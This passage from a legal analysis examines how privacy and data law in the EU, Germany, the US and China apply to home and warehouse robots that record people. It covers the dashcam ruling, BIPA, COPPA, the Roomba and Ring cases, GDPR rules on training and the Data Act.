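*Urteil VI ZR 233/17* (2018), a judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), is a useful precedent for moving cameras. Two cars had collided in Magdeburg while turning left side by side, and each driver blamed the other. One driver offered the court a 40-second clip from his dashboard camera, which regularly filmed for about four hours at a stretch, whether or not anything happened.

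The court held that this continuous recording was unlawful because it was unnecessary. A camera could save a short clip only when a sensor detected a collision or hard braking. Without such safeguards, the driver's interests could not outweigh those of other road users. The court also mentioned blurring people and deleting footage automatically in a way the driver could not prevent, but it did not decide which safeguards would be enough.

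The judges also worried that many such cameras together could produce profiles of people's movements. This worry applies more to a robot maker than to a motorist, because the maker may hold the recordings of its whole fleet.

CMS concludes that a robot may use its cameras to navigate but may not keep everything they capture. By this reasoning, a maker could probably justify keeping the few seconds of footage around a dropped glass, but hardly the whole evening. The ruling is not directly binding on this point because it concerned a public road and applied the German law that the GDPR replaced ten days later. The DSK, the joint body of Germany's data protection authorities, has taken a similar position under the GDPR. It adds that drivers must inform the people they film, though this is difficult from a moving car.

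The court nevertheless allowed the clip as evidence. A guest injured by a robot might therefore be able to use a recording that the maker should not have kept.

### The duty to say that a robot is an AI system

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required makers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list humanoid robots among the systems covered.

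A maker need not tell people that they are interacting with an AI if this is obvious. Visible mechanical parts help a maker claim this exception, but the European Commission limits it to cases that leave almost no doubt. The Commission also rules it out where consumers may include children, elderly people or others who find the interaction less obvious. A home robot will meet such people, so its maker should plan to tell them in words that a child can understand. Neither a sentence in the terms of sale nor an audible tone alone is enough.

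Article 50 of the EU AI Act does little to protect a guest's privacy. The maker must ensure that people who interact with the robot are told it is an AI system, so a guest whom the robot only films from across the room probably gets no notice. The article also requires whoever uses an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it, but private owners are exempt.

When a person operates the robot remotely, Article 50 of the EU AI Act does not require the maker to tell guests that a human is watching through it, and a robot that introduces itself as an AI system could lead them to think no one is. The separate notice required by the GDPR therefore has to explain who can see the images.

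### Conversations under American wiretap law

American wiretap law protects conversations, so it applies to a robot's microphones but generally not to silent video. The federal Wiretap Act prohibits intentionally recording a private conversation unless at least one of the people talking has agreed. Most states follow this rule, known as one-party consent. About a dozen, including California, require all-party consent, meaning that everyone in the conversation must agree, at least in some circumstances.

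If an owner who has agreed to the robot's recordings chats with a friend in front of it, the owner's agreement satisfies the federal rule, which requires the consent of only one person in the conversation. In California, the friend must agree too. If the owner then leaves the room and the friend keeps talking to the cleaner, nobody in the conversation has agreed, so the recording fails even the federal rule.

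The law covers only speakers who reasonably expect that nobody is recording them. Makers will argue that anyone who can see a robot with cameras in its head has given up that expectation. The argument is weaker if the guest assumes the robot only listens for commands. Makers can also argue that they did not record the conversation intentionally, or that a guest who spoke to the robot was speaking to the company.

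Device owners alleged in a lawsuit that Apple's voice assistant, Siri, had recorded private conversations after activating by accident. Apple denied wrongdoing and agreed in 2025 to pay $95 million to settle, so no court decided whether the recordings were lawful.

### Faces and voices in Illinois

Illinois gives bystanders stronger rights than most states do. Its 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires a company to inform people in writing and get a written release before collecting their biometric identifiers, which include voiceprints and scans of face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally. Since 2024, repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as one violation.

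The Illinois Supreme Court held in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) that a claimant does not need to prove any harm beyond a violation of the state's biometric privacy law. In that case, an amusement park had taken a 14-year-old's thumbprint for a season pass without his mother's consent.

In May 2026, journalists, podcasters and voice actors filed nine class actions under BIPA against companies including Amazon, Apple and Google, alleging that the companies had collected their voiceprints for AI. A litigator writing on Mondaq expects the same reasoning to apply to a home robot that scans faces and analyses how people walk. The reasoning fits faces better than gait, which is not on BIPA's list of biometric identifiers. Ordinary photographs are not on the list either, so a guest would have to show that the robot's software had made a template of her face or voice.

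*Zellmer v. Meta* (2024) makes claims harder for people who never used the product. Clayton Zellmer had no Facebook account, but his friends uploaded photos of him, and Facebook's software turned his face into a string of numbers to compare with those of its users. A federal appeals court in California rejected his claim because those numbers could not identify him. Illinois courts do not have to follow that decision, but under its reasoning, a robot that only sorted faces into "family" and "unknown" might fall outside BIPA, while one that remembered a guest by name would not.

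### Children under the COPPA rule

The FTC's Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA) requires companies to get a parent's verifiable consent before they collect personal information online from a child under 13, including video and audio of the child. The rule applies to services directed at children, and to other services only if the company actually knows it is collecting data from a child. This makes the duty narrower than Mondaq suggests when it says home robots may be technically unable to meet it consistently.

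A laundry robot is a product for adults, so its maker may fall outside the rule at first. That could change if an operator sees a toddler on the screen or a reviewer labels a clip "child on floor", because the company could then have actual knowledge that it is recording a child.

The FTC published amendments in April 2025, and companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of them. The amended rule expressly covers biometric identifiers such as voiceprints, facial templates and gait patterns. It also requires separate parental consent before a company discloses a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC stated in its explanation of the rule that disclosing the data to train or develop AI is not integral, so a parent can accept the service and refuse that disclosure.

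The separate consent covers only disclosure to third parties, so it protects children less if the maker trains its own models. The maker still needs a parent's general consent and must explain how it uses the data, but it can ask for consent to collection and use together. The rule also prohibits keeping children's data indefinitely, an issue in the FTC's 2023 case over Amazon's Alexa.

In September 2025, the FTC announced a case against Apitor, a Chinese company that sells programmable toy robots for children aged 6 to 14. Android users had to turn on location sharing to control the robots through Apitor's app. According to the complaint, the app contained another company's software, which collected children's precise locations and sent them to servers in China without their parents' consent. Apitor agreed to delete the data and to pay a $500,000 penalty, which the settlement suspended because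 the company could not pay.

The case shows that COPPA can apply to a robot maker, even for software that another company wrote. But it did not involve cameras, microphones or training. The toys were also plainly for children, so the FTC did not have to show that Apitor knew its users' ages. A case about a household humanoid would be harder to prove.

### A nanny and a visiting child in the kitchen

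Suppose a robot owner's nanny is looking after the owner's daughter and a six-year-old friend while the owner is at work. As the robot empties the dishwasher, the friend tells the nanny that his parents have been shouting at each other. The robot uploads three minutes of video and sound, which the maker stores for training. The owner agreed to this during set-up, but nobody told the nanny or the boy's parents.

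| Who objects | Where they can go | Ground | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanny in Munich | Data protection authority, or a court | No notice, and no legal basis for storing the recording | She must show harm to get compensation |
| Nanny in Munich | Police | German criminal law on recording private speech | Proving intent |
| Boy's parents in Munich | Data protection authority, or a court, on his behalf | As for the nanny, with extra weight because he is a child | They may never learn of the recording |
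| Nanny in Chicago | Court | Wiretap law, and BIPA if the software made a template of her face or voice | Showing that she expected privacy, or that a template exists |
| Boy's parents in Chicago | Court, on his behalf | As for the nanny | As for the nanny |
| Boy's parents in Chicago | FTC or the Illinois attorney general | COPPA | Showing that the maker knew it was recording a child |

In Munich, the maker is the controller, and the owner's agreement does not cover the nanny's or the boy's data. The nanny can ask the maker for a copy of her data and object to its use. The household exemption probably exempts the owner from the GDPR, but German civil law protects privacy between individuals, so the nanny might have a claim against the owner too.

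In Chicago, the owner's absence matters because the consent given during set-up could have satisfied the federal wiretap rule if the owner had been part of the conversation. Illinois requires everyone's consent, but only for secret recordings, and the maker would argue that this one wasn't secret because the robot was in plain sight. The owner might also be a defendant. According to Mondaq, homeowner's insurance could cover a claim by a visitor the robot injures, but probably not a claim for recording that visitor.

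Neither the nanny nor the parents can do anything about the recording until they know about it. In Europe, the maker must tell them. In Illinois, BIPA requires written notice if the maker collects face or voice templates, but the nanny and the parents might learn about ordinary video and sound recording only from the owner.

### Whether people notice lights and sounds

Many devices use a small light to show that they are recording. Much of the research on how bystanders respond concerns camera glasses. A humanoid robot is far more conspicuous, but a guest cannot tell whether it is storing anything just by seeing it.

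In *Mind the Gap*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 232 current or potential wearers of camera glasses and 293 potential bystanders in China. The bystanders wanted more control over data sharing, and more say before recording started, than the wearers were willing to give. In sensitive settings, 65–90% of bystanders said they would take some defensive action. Drawing on earlier research, Wang and colleagues write that recording lights often fail because people cannot see them in bright surroundings or when facing away, and those who do see them may not know what they mean.

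*Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (2025) cites an earlier study in which participants found status lights too subtle and strongly preferred a physical camera shutter. A light doesn't help a blind visitor, and *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (2022) calls for accessible ways for robots to convey what they sense.

For *Privacy Communication Patterns for Domestic Robots* (2024), Windl, Leusmann and colleagues asked 90 people to rate 12 imaginary home assistants. People were more concerned about assistants that could move around and handle objects. Focus groups with 22 participants then came up with 86 ways for a robot to show the state of its camera, microphone or internet connection. Finally, 1,720 people each rated one of these after reading a description of it.

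Eight of the ten best-rated designs physically disabled part of the robot, for example by covering the camera or unplugging the microphone. Participants gave low ratings to a robot that covered its ears with its hands and to one that parked against a pillow to muffle its microphone, evidently because they doubted that either would work. But Windl and colleagues asked people to imagine owning the robot and told them what each signal meant, so the ratings do not show what an unprepared guest would notice. A shutter also cannot help while the robot is working, because the robot needs its camera to see.

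Moving the robot's head is another option. In *For You, Not for Everyone* (2026), Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven tested a small robot tutor with 40 people. For half of them, when a second person was present, the robot scanned the room, turned away from that person and showed its criticism on a screen instead of saying it aloud. All 20 people in this group said the robot had looked around, but only 12 thought it had noticed the other person. Six were unsure and two thought it had not. The experiment was about overhearing rather than recording, but it suggests that people can see a robot's gesture and still misunderstand what the robot has detected.

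Some designs let the bystander send the signal. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of the field, describes BystandARIA, in which a bystander's flashing light tells a camera system whether to blur their face. The system read the light correctly 85% of the time in controlled tests, but lighting, distance and movement affected its accuracy. Guests would also have to carry the light with them.

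None of these studies measured how often visitors notice that a home robot is recording them. Makers could test this cheaply by inviting people into a furnished flat with a working robot and asking them afterwards what it had stored. Until someone runs such a test, a coloured light is weak evidence that guests knew they were being recorded.

### The comparison with a housekeeper

A housekeeper already sees a household's unmade beds and overhears its arguments, and guests don't have to sign a form before the housekeeper comes in. On one view, a robot that does the chores is no different, and may even be more discreet because it doesn't gossip with friends.

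Unlike a robot that records, a housekeeper keeps no copy of what she sees and hears. She may remember that a guest was crying, but she cannot replay the scene or send it to a reviewer in another country. If she repeats what she heard, people can question her memory. Guests can also see her and lower their voices, but they cannot see a robot's remote operator.

A robot's resemblance to a person can also be a drawback. *Rethinking privacy in the age of social robots*, a 2024 dissertation from Delft, argues that machines cause a separate privacy problem when they make people who want to be alone feel that someone else is present. For example, a guest who would undress in front of a washing machine might not do so in front of a humanoid robot, even with its cameras off.

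Comparing a robot to a housekeeper is reasonable for what the robot sees while it works, since guests accept that whoever clears the table will see them. The comparison fails for the stored recording, which is also what the German court objected to in the dashcam case. A robot that discarded its images within seconds would be much more like a housekeeper.

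## Reusing recordings to train models

Once a maker copies a recording into its training set, the recording is used for more than the owner's chore, and new people may look at it to label it. Robot vacuum makers began reusing recordings this way well before humanoid makers did, and two of them ran into trouble.

### What happened with robot vacuums

In December 2022, the journalist Eileen Guo described in *MIT Technology Review* 15 images that Roomba vacuums had taken inside homes in 2020. One showed a young woman on the toilet, and another showed a boy of about eight lying on a hallway floor. iRobot, which makes Roombas, had sent the images to Scale AI, a company that pays people to label training data. Workers in Venezuela then posted them in private online groups. iRobot told Guo it had shared more than two million images with Scale AI.

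iRobot answered that the pictures came from modified test robots that it never sold. Everyone who took one home had signed an agreement to send back video for training, and each robot carried a bright green sticker saying that it was recording. iRobot left it to the testers to keep anything sensitive, including children, out of the robot's way. Several testers told Guo the following month that the company had misled them about who would see the images.

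iRobot had signed agreements from its testers, but these did not stop workers for its labelling contractor from posting the images. The case shows the limits of consent, though it is weak evidence about ordinary Roombas.

Ecovacs, a Chinese company, trained AI models on recordings from its customers' robot vacuums. In October 2024, Australia's ABC reported that owners could join a "product improvement" programme in the company's app, but the app did not tell them what the programme would collect. The privacy policy, kept elsewhere, covered maps of the home, voice recordings, photos and videos. It also let Ecovacs keep using recordings after owners had deleted them in the app. Ecovacs confirmed that it trained AI models on the material and said the vacuums anonymised images before uploading them.

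Owners had to opt in, which is better than many makers offer, but they couldn't know what they were agreeing to. The promise of anonymity also needs checking, because CMS warns that removing identifying details makes a recording anonymous only if no raw copy is kept. Otherwise the data are only pseudonymised, meaning that someone can still link them back to a person, and the GDPR applies in full.

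After the leak, iRobot said it was ending its relationship with the supplier responsible. In December 2025, iRobot filed for bankruptcy, and Picea, its Chinese manufacturer, took it over. A tester's agreement with an American company therefore now benefits a different owner. Neither iRobot nor Ecovacs appears to have published an independent audit of how it handles training images. The larger change since 2022 is that regulators have begun to deal with training directly.

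### How the maker's legal role changes

A robot maker that stores recordings on a warehouse's behalf is a processor, but it becomes a controller once it uses them for its own purposes. CMS applies this to training, fault analysis and product improvement. If the warehouse and the maker plan the training together, they may be joint controllers, who must agree on how to divide their duties.

The warehouse must also decide whether to allow this reuse, because handing over recordings for the maker's own purposes is itself a use of personal data. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, advised in 2022 that a customer such as the warehouse must check whether the specific reuse is compatible with the original purpose and then permit it in writing. A general permission in the service contract is not enough. A warehouse manager who signs the maker's standard terms without that check may be breaking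 the law along with the maker.

In a home, the maker is normally the controller already, so only the purpose changes.

### Whether training fits the original purpose

Article 6(4) of the GDPR lets a controller reuse data without new consent if the new purpose is compatible with the old one. To judge this, the controller must consider the link between the two purposes, its relationship with the people recorded, how sensitive the data are, how reuse could affect those people, and safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

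After a technical failure, the Hungarian internet provider Digi copied customers' data into a test database and forgot to delete the copy after fixing the fault. In *Digi* (2022), the Court of Justice accepted that testing and correcting errors could be compatible with the original purpose of collecting the data, because customers had paid for a service that worked. But Digi broke the law by keeping the database for longer than the repair required.

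By that reasoning, a maker may study a recording to find out why one owner's robot keeps dropping glasses. Training a model for the whole fleet is further from the original purpose, and training one for a different product is further still. The maker's case is also weaker when the recording shows guests, because they are not its customers. Diagnosing the one robot's fault probably passes the compatibility test, but general training on home video probably fails it.

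A maker that fails the change-of-purpose check can still look for a separate legal basis, either consent or legitimate interests. A maker that was previously a processor needs one whether or not it passes. CMS advises companies to make the check an approval step before any field data reach the training team.

The UK has a similar test, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes reuse for scientific research easier and confirms that such research can be commercial. A robotics company might argue that training a new kind of model is research. That argument looks much weaker for routine updates to a product already on sale.

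### The European regulators' three-step test

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models at the request of Ireland's regulator. It confirms that a company can train on personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest, the training is necessary for that interest, and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it. The opinion explicitly does not address the compatibility test or sensitive data, so a maker that meets all three conditions may still have to meet other requirements.

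The interest must be lawful, real and precisely described. A robot maker can easily meet these requirements if it names an aim such as "fewer dropped glasses" and not just "better services".

Necessity is harder to show, because the Board expects a developer to consider whether it could reach the same goal with less personal data or none. For example, a robot that works two hours a day with one camera taking thirty images a second produces 216,000 images a day. If it fails five times that day and the maker keeps only the thirty seconds around each failure, the maker keeps 4,500 images, or about 2% of the total. A maker that says it learns mainly from failures, as 1X has, would struggle to explain why it needs the other 98%. Sound recordings are even harder to justify, because a robot does not need to record dinner conversation to learn to carry a plate.

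Makers also have substitutes for recordings from customers' homes, such as simulation, internet video and paid demonstrators, and 1X and Sunday already use some of them. Makers can fairly argue that none of these reproduces the odd failures of a real household, but that is a reason to collect selected clips, not to film continuously.

The balance depends largely on what people can reasonably expect. The Board looks at their relationship with the company, the nature of the service and the setting in which the company collected the data. It adds that telling people about a use does not by itself make it one they can reasonably expect. An owner who has seen a clear notice in the app might expect the maker to study a failed task. A dinner guest probably expects the robot to see her, but would be surprised if the company used the recording of her to train a model.

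Safeguards can tip the balance. The Board suggests masking personal details, waiting between collection and training so people have time to object, offering an unconditional opt-out, and deleting data on request even where the GDPR does not require it. A maker could have the robot blur people before uploading a clip, then hold the clip for thirty days while the owner reviews it. Only measures that go beyond a company's existing legal duties count as safeguards, so a privacy notice required by law does not.

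Under European law, designers are expected to take account of the state of the art, so the standard rises as hardware improves. CMS notes that some sensor chips can already classify objects and estimate body postures before the robot's main computer receives the image. A maker that uploads raw video therefore has to explain why it did not use such methods.

| What the maker uses for training | Is it necessary? | Would people expect it? | Likely result under the three-step test |
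|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred, silent clip of a dropped glass, with time to refuse | Plausibly | The owner would, a guest might | Probably passes |
| The same clip unblurred, sent to a labelling company | Doubtful, if blurring is possible first | Few would | Probably fails |
| Video and sound of a whole evening | No | No | Fails |
| Images from a bathroom | Hardly ever | No | Fails |

These are estimates, since no European court appears to have applied the test to video from a home robot. Even a clip that passes the test needs the owner's consent under the ePrivacy Directive before it leaves the robot.

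### Sensitive details in ordinary rooms

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of data revealing health, religion, political opinions or sex life, among other things, unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interests is not one of those exceptions. Video of an ordinary bedroom may reveal this kind of information by showing medicine, a prayer mat or who shares the bed.

European authorities have not settled whether such a video is automatically sensitive. Under the Board's lenient 2019 guidelines on video devices, footage of someone in a wheelchair is not in itself health data, but it becomes sensitive if the company uses it to work out something about that person's health. A company training a model to fold sheets is not using the footage for that purpose.

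The Court of Justice has since read Article 9 more broadly. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. It did not matter whether the company was looking for sensitive information. If applied strictly to home video, this ruling would make explicit consent from everyone affected almost the only lawful way to train models on it.

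The Higher Regional Court in Cologne, Germany, was more lenient in May 2025. It refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, even though some would contain sensitive information about other people, partly because Meta was not seeking out that information. But this was an urgent preliminary case about posts that users had made public and could withdraw from training. A guest filmed by a robot in a private flat has not made the footage public and cannot withdraw it.

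A maker can reduce the risk by keeping robots from recording in bedrooms and bathrooms, cropping each image to the object in the robot's hand, and discarding clips that still contain sensitive details.

### The argument over consent

The best argument for training without consent is that a robot maker cannot ask everyone. If consent were the only lawful basis, one guest who had not given it could make an otherwise useful recording unlawful. Makers would then have few recordings from homes with people in them, which are the ones that could teach a robot to slow down near a toddler. Training also doesn't require knowing whose hand is in the way, so the maker can remove much of what identifies people and still use the scene. On this view, good safeguards protect a guest better than consent given by someone else.

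*EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary published on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, supports writing a legitimate-interests basis for AI into the GDPR. It also supports an exception for sensitive data that appear in training sets incidentally.

Opponents can point out that even if guests are hard to reach, the maker can still ask the owner for permission through the owner's account or app. The maker also gets a more valuable product, while guests bear risks and get at most a slightly better robot in someone else's house. People who never learn that they were recorded cannot object, although they most need the right to do so.

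Some of the people who would have to apply a looser rule also oppose it. Kitson (2026), in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, reported that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals in Ireland's financial sector opposed letting organisations develop and run AI on personal data without prior consent. The sample is small and unrelated to robots, but the respondents have no obvious interest in making compliance harder.

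The maker could resolve much of the disagreement by treating the owner and the guests separately, as the GDPR allows. It could ask the owner for consent and rely on legitimate interests for everyone else, provided it blurs them before keeping any recordings. Guests' privacy would still depend on the blurring, which the maker would have to test on people who are sitting, lying down or half hidden behind a door.

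### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission wants to make the legal basis for AI training explicit. On 19 November 2025, it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the proposed Article 88c would let a company pursue the "development and operation of an AI system" as a legitimate interest, unless EU or national law expressly requires consent. Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that people would get an unconditional right to opt out.

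Member states resisted at first. In comments collected in a Council of the EU paper, Latvia objected that an exception for one technology would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reports that governments explicitly opposed Article 88c in April 2026. On 21 October, however, the Council, in which the governments sit, agreed a negotiating position, announced in its *Digital rulebook* (2026), that restored the article as Article 88bis.

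| Question | Law in December 2026 | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a company train on legitimate interests? | Yes, if it passes the usual test | Yes, with AI named in the GDPR | Yes, with AI named in the GDPR |
| Can people refuse? | They can object, but the company may show compelling reasons to continue | Yes, unconditionally | They have the GDPR's existing right to object |
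| May sensitive data remain in a training set? | Only under an existing exception | Yes, if removal takes disproportionate effort | Only incidental leftovers, which the company must delete if it finds them and can |
| What counts as personal data? | Anything about an identifiable person | A narrower definition | The present definition, with new rules on pseudonymised data |
| Is consent necessary to take data off a device? | Yes, with two narrow exceptions | Yes, with more exceptions | Yes, with more exceptions |

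*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the fullest account of the Council's version. Under that version, a company that finds sensitive data it cannot technically delete must keep the data out of the model's output and away from third parties. This exception covers only residual data that the company did not set out to collect. The Council's presidency had suggested that limit in an earlier Council of the EU paper. The exception would help a maker whose clips happen to show a medicine bottle, but it would be much less help to one that records bedrooms every day and knows what they are likely to contain.

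The privacy group noyb, led by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems, thinks the Council has given AI companies almost everything. noyb's *AI* describes the result as "digital expropriation", in which a company's interest automatically overrides people's rights. It also argues that the safeguards in Article 88bis add nothing because they would already apply under the existing GDPR.

The second criticism is stronger than the first. Cornelißen explains that the new article refers to the existing legitimate-interests rule, which includes weighing people's interests. A robot maker would still have to justify filming a guest, although it would no longer have to argue that AI development is a legitimate interest, which was the easy part. The Council's version seems to give people a weaker right to refuse than the Commission's, which would let them opt out unconditionally.

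The Council would also leave the rule on taking data off a device in the ePrivacy Directive. Its new list of uses that need no consent includes security, audience measurement and a service that the user has requested, "including its functions", but not AI training. A robot maker might argue that learning is one of the robot's functions. Unless that argument succeeds, 1X would still have to ask the owner before uploading the video.

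Under the Council's text, pseudonymised data would not count as personal data for an outside company that cannot identify anyone from them. A firm that bought heavily masked robot recordings might then not have to follow the GDPR when using them. A labelling company working for the robot's maker would still have to, because the text would apply the GDPR to processors whether or not they can identify anyone.

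None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, but noyb lists Germany among the supporters. Both may be partly right, because the German objections Rudl describes concern cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, not the AI article.

The European Parliament has an equal say with the Council, and its members remain divided. Members presented a first draft report on 13 July 2026 (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*). The draft would strengthen privacy protections, according to MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*. Members have since proposed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy alone (noyb, *Ranking*). Rudl expects Parliament's position in February 2027, and negotiations with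 the Council can start only after that.

This package is separate from the omnibus on the AI Act. Parliament approved the AI Act omnibus on 16 June 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), and it has been in force since July. It postpones deadlines under the Act and does not give robot makers a new basis for training on home video.

### Alexa, Ring and deleted models in the United States

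American regulators have acted against companies that trained models on recordings from people's homes. On 31 May 2023, the FTC announced two cases against Amazon businesses.

In the Alexa case, the government alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely and did not fully honour parents' deletion requests, erasing some audio files but keeping written transcripts. The recordings were valuable for improving the software because children speak differently from adults. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay a $25 million penalty, delete inactive child accounts, and stop using recordings and location data to build or improve products once a customer had asked to have them deleted. The order did not require Amazon to delete Alexa's existing models.

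The case against Ring, Amazon's home camera company, involves a product closer to a household robot. According to the FTC, Ring let employees and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine view customers' private videos whether or not their work required it. One employee watched thousands of recordings from at least 81 women's cameras, many in bedrooms and bathrooms. Until January 2018, Ring also used customers' videos to train algorithms without proper notice or consent, relying on a phrase about "product improvement and development" in its terms.

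Ring settled for $5.8 million, which the FTC used for refunds. Ring also had to delete the videos and face data it obtained before 2018, along with any models and algorithms derived from them. Having to delete models could cost a robot maker far more than the payment. A company that trains one shared model on recordings from thousands of homes might have to retrain it from an earlier version, and it is technically difficult to determine whether removing recordings from a finished model works.

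Both cases ended in settlements, so no court ruled on the training itself, and the Alexa case rested largely on the special rules for children. The FTC may also be less willing to demand such remedies now. In July 2025, the White House told it to review past orders that unduly burden AI innovation, and that December the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing service. None of this gives robot makers permission to train on bedroom video, but the threat of losing a model is less certain than it looked in 2023.

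California has the closest American equivalent to the EU's purpose test. Under its privacy regulations, a company's use of data must be reasonably necessary and proportionate, and match either what the consumer reasonably expects or another disclosed purpose that fits the context. For anything else, the company needs consent. The regulations give two examples that are relevant to robots. Using data to repair errors in the service a customer requested is strongly linked to the original purpose, while using files from a cloud storage service to develop an unrelated face recognition service is only weakly linked to it.

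A fleet-wide update that helps a robot fold shirts falls between those examples. The maker has a good case if the owner's robot gets the update and the maker explained the training prominently, but a poor one if it uses the same video to build a security product. Owners cannot sue over this rule, so enforcement depends on the state's privacy agency and attorney general. The attorney general used it in July 2025 against Healthline, a health website that had given advertisers the titles of articles people read. Healthline paid $1.55 million to settle.

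### Consent and robot rules in China

China's Personal Information Protection Law is stricter as written. It has no legitimate-interests ground, so a company without consent has to rely on one of a few others, such as necessity for a contract, a legal duty or an emergency. A maker can rely on its contract to process the images a robot needs to clear the table, but training its next AI model on those images is not necessary for that contract.

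The maker therefore needs consent from the owner and anyone else identifiable in a recording before training on it. Sensitive information requires separate consent, which the maker cannot bundle with agreement to other terms. This category includes biometric data, medical details and everything about children under 14. Properly anonymised data fall outside the law, so Chinese makers have an even stronger reason than European ones to remove people from the images before training.

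In 2024, a Beijing court took a narrow view of permission to train. A voice actor had made recordings for a media company, which gave them to a software firm that built a synthetic voice from them. The court held that owning the copyright in the recordings did not include the right to use her voice in this way, and awarded her 250,000 yuan. The ruling depended on listeners being able to recognise her in the product. A person in the background of a training video would find it harder to win, because a robot that learns to fold towels from the video does not reproduce anything recognisable about that person. Chinese courts have not yet issued a final judgment in a case about a robot's own recordings.

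China regulates embodied AI, meaning AI with a physical body, through the general law and a growing set of narrower rules. The government's February 2026 standards plan for humanoid robots covers limits on sensing, the collection of biometric data and signals that show people what a robot is recording. Shenzhen requires robots in its public trials to store data locally and have a single control that turns off their sensors. Several leading makers have signed a voluntary industry code on privacy.

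Separate national measures on AI services that imitate human personality give users the right to copy and delete their data. The regulator's December 2025 draft of the measures also barred providers from training on users' interactions without separate consent. These rules matter most for companion robots and may not cover a laundry robot that doesn't converse with users.

Face recognition rules in force since June 2025 generally require a device to store face data locally unless the person separately consents to its transmission. The rules exempt the development of face recognition technology and the training of its algorithms, but the consent requirements of the general law still apply to that work. A maker must therefore still ask before collecting face data in customers' homes for these purposes.

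## Who owns and may use the machine's data

Privacy law protects the people in a recording, but a robot also collects data about its own work, such as how hard it grips, how far it walks and how often it drops a box. The maker and the customer both tend to claim these data as their own. The maker wants them for training, while the customer may want them to plan repairs, change suppliers or find out what caused an accident.

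### Why "ownership" is mostly the wrong word

Any number of parties can have a copy of a robot's data at the same time, unlike the robot itself. A warehouse, the robot's maker and a repair company could all hold the same force readings. Most legal systems therefore do not treat a sensor reading as property. They have separate rules for who can obtain it, what each holder may do with it and who can keep it from others.

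Some laws let a company stop others from copying or using information, but none fits a robot's raw data well. Copyright protects creative work, and automatic filming of a warehouse aisle usually involves no creative choices. Trade secret law protects confidential business information against theft and leaks, but not against someone who measures the same thing independently. The EU also protects databases that are expensive to compile, but not databases of readings from connected products.

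That last exclusion comes from the European Union's Data Act, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023). According to its preamble, rights of access and use are preferable to exclusive rights because both the maker and the user contribute to the data. Makers often control the data through the technical design of their products, "despite having no legal right to those data".

A December 2022 Chinese government policy similarly separates the rights to hold data, to process and use it, and to market products made from it. The UK has no general equivalent of the Data Act. A 2025 law lets ministers create data-access schemes for particular industries, but none appears to cover robots.

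### How the Data Act applies to a robot

The Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025. It covers connected products, meaning items that collect data about their use or surroundings and can transmit that data. CMS's *Data Act and Physical AI* counts humanoids and domestic robots as connected products. Prototypes are exempt, so a humanoid that its maker is still developing might fall outside the law even while it carries boxes at a customer's site.

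The user is whoever owns, rents or leases the robot, or receives related services such as fleet-management software. In a factory, the user is normally the business, not the worker beside the robot. The data holder is whoever controls access to the data, usually the robot's maker.

Before the customer signs, the seller or lessor must explain what data the robot can generate, roughly how much, and how the customer can get them. The provider of the robot's online services must also disclose whether it expects to use the data itself and for what purposes. When 1X starts selling NEO in Europe, it will have to give buyers details that its pre-order terms leave out.

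The user can ask for the robot's "readily available" data, meaning data that the holder has or can get without disproportionate effort. The holder must provide the data free of charge, in a machine-readable format and at the same quality as its own. The user can also tell the holder to send the data to a third party, such as an independent repair company. The holder may charge the third party reasonable compensation. The largest online platforms, which the EU has designated as gatekeepers, cannot receive data this way.

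Makers must also design robots placed on the market after 12 September 2026 so that users can access the data by default. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions Data Act* (2026) explains that the relevant date is when the maker first supplies each individual robot, not when it launched the model. A maker therefore cannot avoid the duty by continuing to sell an older model.

Start-ups may be exempt from all these duties. The Data Act's rules on user access do not apply to robots from a company with fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, unless it is linked to a larger company or works as a subcontractor. A customer of a young humanoid company should check the company's size before relying on the Act.

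### A warehouse asks for the data from 50 robots

Suppose a warehouse in Rotterdam leases 50 humanoid robots from their maker, which supplied 30 in August 2026 and 20 in November. As the user, the warehouse can request data from all 50, but only the November robots must have built-in access to their data.

| What the warehouse asks for | Can it probably get it? | Main reason | What is unsettled |
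|---|---|---|---|
| Joint positions, speeds and forces | Yes | They are direct measurements | Very little |
| Camera video | Yes, if the robot stores or sends it and privacy law permits | The cameras work as sensors | Whether courts will accept this reasoning |
| Processed map | Probably not, but it can get the scans behind the map | The maker's software infers the map from several sensors | How much processing puts a map out of reach |
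| Labels from the maker's reviewers | Probably not | They result from the maker's extra work | Whether a simple "failed" mark counts |
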